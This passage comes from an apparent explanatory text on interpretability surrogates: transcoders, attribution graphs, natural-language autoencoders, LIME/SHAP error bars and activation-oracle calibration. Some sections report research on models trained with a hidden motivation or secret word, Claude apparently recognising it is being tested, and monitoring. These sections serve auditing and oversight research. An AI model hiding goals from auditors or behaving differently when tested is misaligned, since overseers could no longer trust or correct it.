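The first part penalizes errors in reproducing the MLPs. The second is a sparsity penalty that increases with each active unit's activity and the combined size of all its writing weights. The researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. Neither part rewards the transcoder for using the same steps as the network.

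Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million units, with about 88 active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million units, with 235 active on average, and an error of 21.7 percent.

### The replacement model

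Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output for that of every MLP. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. That gap is large even for a fairly hard test, which included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Errors build up because an error at one layer changes the input to the next.

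To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer, and they fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, even if the transcoder's units are random, so the match is no evidence that the replacement follows the same steps as the original.

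The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active unit feeds each later unit and the output. The graph for the prompt "36+59=" in Haiku has several parallel paths. One combines the final digits 6 and 9 into a sum ending in 5, while others estimate the total, and together they give 95. But the graph is of the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis that Haiku itself adds this way. Ameisen and colleagues say they use the graphs to generate hypotheses that need testing.

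### Testing the graphs by intervention

A researcher tests a graph by changing a unit's contribution inside the original network and checking whether later units and the output change as the graph predicts. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the units for the final digit 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9. Reversing the units for the 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

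In a broader test on 20 prompts, they also removed each unit in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later units. The sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. In another, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers.

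Some of this agreement is built into the method. When attention patterns are frozen, fixed weights determine one unit's direct effect on another, so an intervention is almost certain to confirm it. Only the indirect effects test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers often had to set units to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

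Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often than smaller ones did, but their responses to interventions showed signs of being slightly less faithful.

Interventions on one unit at a time can also miss much of what the units do. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single unit of a cross-layer transcoder usually has no effect, because other units do the same work. On average, only about 185 units had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and about 255 in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by changing groups of related units together, but someone has to choose the groups.

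Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied the small language model GPT-2 on a task whose mechanism researchers had already partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the correct completion is a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire's transcoder, the interpretable replacement, also had units for larger numbers. But the most influential of them mainly promoted end years above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire had selected the units with a prompt about 1711, which may explain why some were so narrow. Still, the transcoder seems to have divided up the comparison differently from the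 neurons it replaced.

### A unit that memorizes one input

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a real language model, so it is hard to prove that a transcoder has it wrong. Olah instead built a target whose mechanism is obvious. It replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in the training lists is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists learned almost exactly these two units for each number.

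Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear again and again, in 5 percent of the data. The transcoder now formed a unit that responds to $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b).$$

The units for the first three numbers also shifted so that they stayed off when $p$ appeared. The target does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder had memorized something that the target had not. The sparsity penalty favored this because computing the answer for $p$ properly takes three active units, while memorizing it takes only one. Olah found that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether such units formed.

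A version with round numbers shows the problem. Suppose the inputs are lists of three non-negative numbers and the replacement has four units. The first, $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, adds its value to all three outputs. The second, $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-x_3)$, adds its value only to the first output. The other two, $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-x_3)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_3-x_1-x_2)$, add theirs only to the second and third outputs, respectively.

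| Input | Target's output | Replacement's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the data contain only the repeated list and lists with a single non-zero entry, the replacement has perfect fidelity. But lowering the first number slightly, as in the third row, also lowers the replacement's other two outputs, whereas each output in the target depends only on its own input.

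### Jacobian matching

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the target's responses as well as its outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At (1, 1, 1), the target's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the replacement's consists entirely of ones. Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences to the training penalty:

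$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2.$$

In this example the extra penalty is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Calculating the full table for a real layer requires too much compute, so Olah estimates the sum from how both versions respond to changes in random directions. Adding this penalty removed the memorizing unit in the toy case, but some other units stayed slightly distorted.

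A transcoder can partly satisfy the penalty without getting the mechanism right. A unit with large weights and a very negative offset is barely active, so it adds little to a sparsity penalty that depends on the amount of activity, but its large weights still change the slope. Olah reports that a sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active units helps considerably.

Matching the original network's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons that also help represent other concepts. If one concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian will contain one large effect for that concept and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons help represent. Olah thinks a readable replacement should leave out the small effects. Someone then has to decide which mismatches come from leaving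 them out and which are errors. Olah presents these ideas as a very preliminary note, and the evidence for the remedy comes from a toy problem.

### A step that disappears

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives an example in which the replacement leaves out a whole step. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

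$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is "exclusive or" and each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ equals 1, and if they are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron,

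$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which equals 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, with 32 units available per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough pressure for sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it used a one-step lookup table in place of the network's two-step calculation. It used eight units in the first layer and none in the second. Four units each detect one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true" and write the correct values for both layers. The other four each detect when the two members of a pair are the same and cancel the corresponding values.

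Changing an intermediate value exposes the difference between the network and the transcoder. Let $a$ and $c$ be true and $b$ and $d$ false, so that $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If we force $e$ to 0 between the layers, the network's second layer computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 and the answer changes. If the transcoder were right, the first layer would already have written $i$ directly, and forcing $e$ to 0 would make no difference. When the researchers cut the connection between the two layers, the network stopped working.

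The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it depends on the combined length of a unit's writing weights. Suppose a unit has activity 1, $c$ is 1, and writing to a layer takes weights of length 1. The penalty for writing to one layer is then tanh(1), or about 0.76. Writing to two layers gives a combined length of $\sqrt2$ and a penalty of about 0.89, whereas two separate units, one in each layer, would have a total penalty of 1.52. An active unit can therefore also write the result of a later step with very little added penalty.

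A lookup table needs many units in total, but few are active for any one input, and the penalty applies only to active units. The total matters only when the transcoder runs out of units. With ten pairs instead of two, the same rule would have 1,024 "true" combinations, far too many for a transcoder of this size to give each its own unit. The researchers accept that larger problems may make lookup tables impractical and force a transcoder to keep intermediate steps.

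### Does matching every layer fix the steps?

Before this result, it seemed plausible that transcoders would stay close to the original network, because they have to match it after each layer. Similarly, Olah remarks that forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step would probably make them the same program.

In the XOR case, the cross-layer transcoder met that constraint on every possible input but still took different steps, because it computed the second layer's result from the original inputs instead of from the first layer's result. A sorting program could do the same by using the unsorted list to look up each intermediate arrangement.

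The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders, in which each layer has its own units that can write only to that layer. These reproduced the network perfectly too, but the second layer's units read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. Two standard tools with perfect scores therefore gave different circuits for the same network. Méloux and colleagues had already found several consistent explanations inside one tiny network, some of which interventions could not distinguish. Here an intervention does distinguish the two circuits, because cutting the link between the layers has a different effect in each.

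Real language models are harder to judge because nobody knows the true circuit, so the researchers looked for indirect signs in GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers when measured with a cross-layer transcoder. When measured with per-layer transcoders, the influence grew about evenly with depth.

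The two tools can also lead to different conclusions about what a model knows. The MIT licence, a common software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma completes this phrase with "sell", the cross-layer graph looks like pure memorization, because its links run almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer. The per-layer graph instead shows general units for lists of present-tense verbs working together with units for words about selling.

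Some independent evidence supports the general units. They responded in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This shows that Gemma's output is sensitive to what the units represent, which the cross-layer graph left out. It doesn't prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, and the researchers acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders may have invented intermediate structure in this case.

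Ameisen and colleagues had seen the same trade-off. Paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps in cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in per-layer ones. For a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph had a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen units, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into a single early layer. If several layers only strengthen the same signal, collapsing them makes the graph easier to read and loses little. But in the per-layer graph they also noticed Copenhagen and Denmark units reinforcing each other, an interaction that didn't appear in the cross-layer graph.

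An obvious fix is to penalize a unit separately for each layer it writes to. The XOR researchers considered this the most promising option but had not tested it. Another researcher tried it on the open model Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active units were spread across the layers.

### Does a skipped step matter?

One critic of the XOR study replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about the network's behavior on new inputs. The training data included all 16 ordinary inputs, so the critic suggested testing values other than +1 and −1. For instance, if $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=0.6$ and $d=-0.6$, the network's final neuron gives 0.2. There is no particular reason to expect a lookup table built for 16 cases to give the same value. If the table matched the network on every input, the critic would have little objection left.

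The response was that someone may still want to know which of two equivalent methods a network uses, for example to multiply. An auditor checking whether a model works through a problem or recalls a memorized answer wants to know this, and so does the engineer who forces $e$ to 0.

A simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs often doesn't match it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small language models trained on sequences of brackets. The sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the task was to predict the type of each closing bracket. The first layer appeared to compute how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second appeared to use that depth to find the bracket that needed closing.

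The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention, which compares lists of 32 numbers, by keeping only the directions along which the lists varied most. With as few as four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100 percent of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified model seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Knowing only that a depth is odd may be enough to find the right bracket in a simple sequence, but in a longer one the model can confuse depth five with depth three or seven.

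Another simplification erred in the other direction, making the original seem better at handling deep nesting than it was. It made the second layer attend only to the single highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original on every test except sequences nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

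Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but showed no such gap on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest when the code repeated a name that had appeared earlier. In the cases of this kind that the original model got right, a version with one simplified attention component agreed with it 75 percent of the time on Java and as little as 61 percent on the other languages.

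One likely reason is that a feature can matter a lot while accounting for little of the variation in a network's activity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly using only the two directions in which its activity varied most, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

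These experiments used small networks and simplified the networks' own activity instead of using transcoders. But a transcoder is also fitted to a particular collection of text, and can fail on text unlike it. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they traced how Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the activity on the scrambled words appeared in the graph as reconstruction error, so the failure was at least visible, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

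### Translating activity into text

A newer approach describes a network's internal activity in ordinary sentences instead of as a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives the list of numbers from a point inside the original model and describes it in words. The other is given only the description and has to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original numbers.

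This is another fidelity test, applied to internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase as a code for something no human reader would take it to mean. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training and came to include, for example, what the model had inferred about a user's occupation.

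The descriptions can also be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example that wrongly attributes phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" to the text. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

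In one Anthropic test, the right answer was known because researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. They then asked automated auditors to find the motivation. Without the training data that had implanted it, auditors who could read the descriptions succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without the descriptions, even when they had other interpretability tools. The descriptions therefore carry real information about the model, although most audits that used them still failed.

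Other findings have no such answer to compare with. On 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude recognized it was being tested, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The low rate in ordinary conversations makes it unlikely that the method produces this theme everywhere, but it can't show that 26 percent is correct.

Even an accurate description covers only what is present at one point in a network, not how it got there or what happens to it next. Researchers can test for steps more directly with problems that require a known intermediate result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use this kind of test to evaluate the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts represented at a model's middle layers and is unrelated to Jacobian matching. Their improved version more reliably identified the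 intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

### A change of priorities

The two best-known industry teams in this field have moved away from trying to reconstruct every step. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into readable components, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

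One of Lindsey's reasons is urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less, and investigators increasingly need to know why a model misbehaved. Lindsey also says that translating a model's activity into text is more tractable than giving a complete account of its mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Anthropic already uses these translation tools in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

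Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about understanding the mechanisms and thinks it was a mistake to study a second model at all. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in current networks are readable as they stand. After ordinary design improvements to an image network, he found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, although that layer had once seemed unreadable. If he is right, researchers could study a network's own parts without having to ask whether a replacement follows the same steps.

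Researchers could still describe the parts wrongly. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one unit as representing sums that end in 5, based on the text that followed where it was active. When they plotted its activity over every two-digit addition, they found that it responded when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9.

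## How certain can one be of a surrogate's explanation?

Since any readable account of a model can be wrong, its users need to know how likely it is to be right. Many tools now attach a probability or an error bar to an explanation. Such a number can express three kinds of confidence:

1. Confidence in the answer is the probability that the target assigns to its own output.
2. Confidence in the match is the probability that the surrogate gives the same output as the target.
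3. Confidence in the reasons is the probability that the target produced its output for the reasons the surrogate gives.

Confidence in the target's answers and in the surrogate's agreement with them can both be well calibrated while confidence in the surrogate's explanation has no basis. In the earlier example, the target uses only $x_1$, the surrogate uses only $x_2$, and the two inputs agree in 98 percent of cases. Suppose the target gives every answer with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, and the surrogate's maker reports a 98 percent chance that it matches the target. Both figures are correct, but the surrogate's explanation is wrong for every answer because it gives $x_2$ as the reason and the target never uses $x_2$.

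An analyst can check the 90 percent by counting correct answers and the 98 percent by running both models. To check confidence in the reasons, the analyst needs cases where someone already knows the target's real reasons.

### What an error bar measures

Let the target be $f(x) = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the surrogate be a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line is

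$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x, x^2)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \frac{0}{1/3} = 0,$$

because the curve falls on the left exactly as much as it rises on the right. An analyst who samples 10,000 inputs gets a slope very close to 0, and the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.010. But the target's own slope at $x = 0.5$ is 1, so the interval would have to be about a hundred times wider to include it.

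With a million samples, the interval shrinks to about ±0.001, still centered near 0. More data makes the analyst more certain of the best-fitting line's slope, but that slope is the wrong answer to a question about $x = 0.5$. The interval only estimates how much the slope would change if the analyst drew new inputs and refitted the line.

A fidelity test would show that this surrogate fits poorly, since a flat line has an $R^2$ of 0. The test would help less if $x$ ran only from 0 to 1. The best line would then have a slope of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.94, with an interval of about ±0.006 around that $R^2$ for 10,000 samples, even though the target's slope is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$.

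### Regression with the wrong formula

Statisticians call a regression misspecified when its formula doesn't have the same form as the relationship it describes. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2019), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, explain what the coefficients then mean. They define them, without assuming that the true relationship is linear, as the values that minimize the average squared error over the whole population:

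$$\beta = \arg\min_{b}\, E\big[(Y - b'X)^2\big].$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs, and for a surrogate, $Y$ is the target's output. More data brings the fitted coefficients closer to $\beta$ but doesn't reduce the gap between the best line and the curve. Berk and colleagues therefore recommend reading a coefficient as the change in the best linear approximation when one input increases by one unit, not as the change in the output.

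The best approximation also depends on which inputs are common. For $x^2$ with $x$ spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, the best line has a slope of $a + b$. If one group of patients has values between 0 and 1 and another has values between 1 and 2, lines fitted separately to each group will have slopes of 1 and 3, although the target applies the same formula to everyone. Berk and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical study of pay, where the same curve relates pay to education for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of education. An analyst who fits straight lines may wrongly conclude that education affects men's and women's pay differently.

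Misspecification can also make the usual error bar too narrow for the one thing it measures. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2015), in *Models as Approximations*, show that a curved relationship makes the fitted slope vary from sample to sample even if the outputs contain no noise. This matters for surrogates, because many targets always give the same output for the same input. In the $x^2$ example, the usual formula gives the slope a variance of about $0.27/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The "sandwich" formula, which doesn't assume that the line is right, gives

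$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{E\big[(x^2-\tfrac13)^2\,x^2\big]}{\big(E[x^2]\big)^2} \approx \frac{0.42}{n}.$$

The correct interval for 10,000 samples is therefore about ±0.013. The usual interval contains the best line's slope only about 88 percent of the time, not the intended 95 percent.

The correction can change a conclusion. In Berk and colleagues' data on 10,000 arrested people, age at first charge was a significant predictor of the number of charges under the usual formula ($p = 0.001$) but not under the sandwich formula ($p = 0.19$).

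Confidence in the match is easier to get right. Berk and colleagues suggest widening the interval around each prediction until it contains the desired share of observed outputs. For the flat line, $\tfrac13 \pm 0.57$ contains 95 percent of the target's outputs, and the same will hold for new inputs from the same distribution. But the interval misses the target's output for every input below −0.95 or above 0.95, and for no others. The surrogate is calibrated on average even though its zero slope implies that $x$ has no effect.

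None of these intervals accounts for the choice of formula, which can matter more than sampling error. *Strong model dependence in statistical analysis* (Copas and Eguchi, 2018) estimates the risk of heart disease in the third of four blood-pressure groups, where 20 of 224 people had the disease. One of its models raises the log-odds by the same amount from each group to the next, and another raises the risk only in the highest group. Both pass a standard test of fit. Converted from log-odds, the 95 percent interval for the risk is 7.7 to 11.9 percent under the first model and 4.6 to 7.2 percent under the second. Each interval is calculated as if its model were correct, which is why the two don't overlap.

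### Error bars on local explanations

LIME fits a linear formula to a random sample of variants of one input, so its coefficients have the same problems. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) identifies three sources of uncertainty: the random draw of variants, settings such as the size of the neighbourhood, and differences between cases in how credible the explanations look.

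One test of LIME used artificial data in which a decision tree sorted cases into six groups, and three of eight features determined the label within each group. LIME was used to explain a random forest trained on this data, with 100 runs on one case from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly chose the features the tree had used for sorting instead of the three that mattered locally. Repeating the runs couldn't reveal this, because most of them made the same mistake. For one case, LIME chose the right three features when the neighbourhood was made ten times smaller.

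In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and used LIME to explain its output for two defendants. They considered the explanations trustworthy because LIME chose much the same features in every run and for both defendants, although their own artificial data show that a stable explanation can be wrong.

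BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, from Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put an interval around each coefficient without repeated runs. They model the target's output for a variant $z$ as

$$f(z) = \phi \cdot z + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{Var}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)},$$

where $\phi$ holds the coefficients, $\varepsilon$ is the error and $\pi(z)$ is larger for variants that count more, such as those close to the original input. The method starts with a wide range of possible coefficients and narrows it using the target's outputs. The result is a 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent chance of containing the coefficient if the model's assumptions are right.

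Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 variants and counted how often they contained the "true" coefficient, defined as the one the same method gives with 10,000 variants. Across 13 sets of cases, BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91.4 to 97.2 percent of the time, and BayesSHAP's 87.9 to 98.4 percent. Because of that definition, the results show good calibration for sampling error only. A narrow interval around 0 would count as correct in the $x^2$ example.

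The method also estimates how badly the linear formula fits. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of variants grows without limit, the uncertainty about the coefficients falls to zero and the error term converges to the remaining misfit. For $x^2$ with every input weighted equally, a reader would see a slope of 0.00 ± 0.01 and a typical error of 0.30. The error is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which coefficient is wrong, and it stays small when a surrogate matches the outputs for the wrong reasons.

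In a smaller test, Slack and colleagues did use a target with known reasons, a function of two inputs with a different linear formula in each quarter of the plane. Explanations with narrower intervals tended to have coefficients closer to the true ones. This is probably because variants near a border between quarters follow different formulas, so a single linear formula fits them badly, which both widens the interval and distorts the coefficients. Width can therefore be a useful warning when every explanation uses the same number of variants. If an analyst instead adds variants until the interval is narrow, the coefficients are still distorted, but the width no longer shows it.

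*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes a method that aims to get narrow intervals from fewer queries by choosing the variants expected to be most informative. It reports narrower 90 percent intervals than BayesLIME's on credit and income data. The method reduces sampling error, but a narrower interval is not evidence that the linear formula describes the target.

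### The target's confidence on altered inputs

The target model's confidence in its answers can also affect an explanation, because LIME and SHAP query the model on inputs unlike its training data. In *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that three image classifiers tended to become less well calibrated as more of a photograph was blanked out. They then adjusted each classifier's probabilities according to how much of the image was blank. This reduced the largest calibration error by 85 to 96 percent without changing the classes the models chose.

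The explanations then more closely matched the regions people consider important and the location of the object. Neither result shows that the explanations became more faithful, because a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on the background would score badly on both measures. The adjustment also changes the probabilities being explained, so the new explanations describe the adjusted model.

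### Refitting and comparing models

Researchers can also measure uncertainty by repeating the whole analysis under different conditions. What they vary determines which errors they can detect.

CXPlain, a comparison method in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022), trains a separate model to produce attributions and refits it on resampled data to get 95 percent intervals. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) adds standard errors, intervals and $p$-values to a regression fitted to the target's outputs, but treats the features, which SHAP chooses beforehand, as fixed. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) lists the choice of surrogate structure as a source of uncertainty, but holds it fixed and studies the uncertainty from the sampling of variants and from the target itself. All three therefore leave out the possibility that the surrogate has the wrong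 form.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) compares its intervals with how much attributions change when researchers retrain the target on resampled data. This comparison helps someone who wants to know whether a pattern would hold in a new data set. But an applicant who asks why a particular model refused a loan wants to know about that model, not others the lender might have trained.

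Importance ranges across near-equal models, which Fisher and colleagues used on COMPAS, account for the choice of model within a class, but they can be unstable. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* resampled a data set of 124 cases 500 times and found that the number of near-equal models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models didn't need it, while in another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model did. The paper proposes combining the importance values from all the resamples into one distribution, which accounts for both sampling and the choice of model within the class.

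The researchers connect this distribution with the process that produced the data by assuming that models which approximate the process well in their errors also approximate it well in the importance they give each feature. They show that this assumption is realistic for some model classes, including linear models. But the assumption is a version of the inference from matching outputs to matching reasons, so the method can't be evidence for that inference. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends importance ranges to cases where a relevant variable is missing from the data.

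*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead gives each explanation a reliability score based on how much several models with equivalent predictions agree on the reasons. It recommends reporting explanations that score above 0.7 and flagging those below 0.5 as uncertain. Explanations above 0.7 had an 89.2 percent chance of agreeing with those of a fifth model that was not used to compute the score. The score measures agreement among models, which can share a mistake. It is evidence about a target's reasons only if the target resembles the models that agree.

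### Checking confidence against known reasons

To calibrate their confidence in surrogates' explanations, researchers need targets whose reasons they know and a rule for what counts as a correct explanation. They also need to record their confidence in each explanation before checking it, then count how often explanations given, say, 90 percent confidence were right. Estimating that frequency to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 test cases.

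Suppose an analyst fits linear surrogates to 100 test targets, of which 60 are linear and 40 are curved like $x^2$. For each target, the analyst estimates the slope at one input, such as $x = 0.5$, with a 95 percent interval. About 57 of the 60 intervals for linear targets will contain the true slope, but none of the 40 for curved targets will. The analyst can therefore be only about 57 percent confident that a given interval contains the true slope. That figure applies only to new targets with a similar mix of linear and curved functions, and perhaps nobody knows the mix among the models used in hospitals or banks.

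Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, made this kind of check for explanations of processes in the world. They trained a network on simulated data sets to estimate how much changing each feature would change the outcome. Because they had written the simulations, they could compute the true effects. They resampled each data set 100 times to get confidence intervals. They reported that the intervals were not calibrated, but the estimated uncertainty was still informative, with a rank correlation with the actual error between 0.65 and 0.90.

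Another of their tests shows how far off a narrow interval can be. They took data from an e-mail marketing experiment, in which the outcome was whether each customer visited a website, and added a column containing that outcome plus noise. Changing a number in that column can't make anyone visit the site, so the column's true effect is zero. Their method estimated an effect of 1.03, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.32. An established method for estimating treatment effects gave 1.08, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.09.

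Language models can state how confident they are in their own explanations, and this may differ from their confidence in their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. The ratings didn't predict whether an answer was correct. But for the leading proprietary models, explanations given with higher confidence were more helpful for predicting the model's behaviour. Smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

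*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) is the most direct calibration study. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The researchers used target models trained to hint at a secret word but never write it. The oracle had to name the secret word, out of 20 possible words, from the target's internal activity alone. Each of four oracles made 6,000 attempts with each method of measuring confidence.

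| How the researchers measured confidence | Share of answers correct | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | .562–.783 | .404–.531 |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | .037–.255 | .666–.905 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | .057–.177 | .724–.887 |
| Oracle scores each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | .078–.131 | .922–.959 |

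The ranges cover the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the frequency of correct answers, so .1 means a gap of ten percentage points. Separation is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, and assigning confidence at random would give .5.

The confidence numbers the oracles gave were useless. One oracle output "100" almost every time and was right on 22 percent of attempts. Agreement among repeated answers was a much better measure of confidence. In one pair of examples, an oracle gave 100 percent confidence for both a correct and an incorrect answer, but 75 percent of its sampled answers agreed in the first case and only 10 percent in the second. Scoring the listed words worked best. For every oracle, at least 90 percent of the most confident half of those answers were right.

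Repeated sampling works here partly because the researchers could check its results against the truth. They knew the secret words, and there were only five, so they could adjust how varied the samples were to bring the rate of agreement close to the rate of correct answers. The 100 matching runs of LIME on a single case were not checked against a known answer.

An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has neither a list of possibilities nor solved examples. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest and most important case. They suggest using the confidence scores to decide which answers to check first, since a good ranking matters more for that purpose than a calibrated probability.

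## What happens when people rely on a surrogate that gives the wrong reasons?

An unfaithful surrogate can make a fair model look discriminatory or hide real discrimination. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists fitted a readable formula to its scores and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than otherwise similar white defendants.

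### ProPublica's formula for COMPAS

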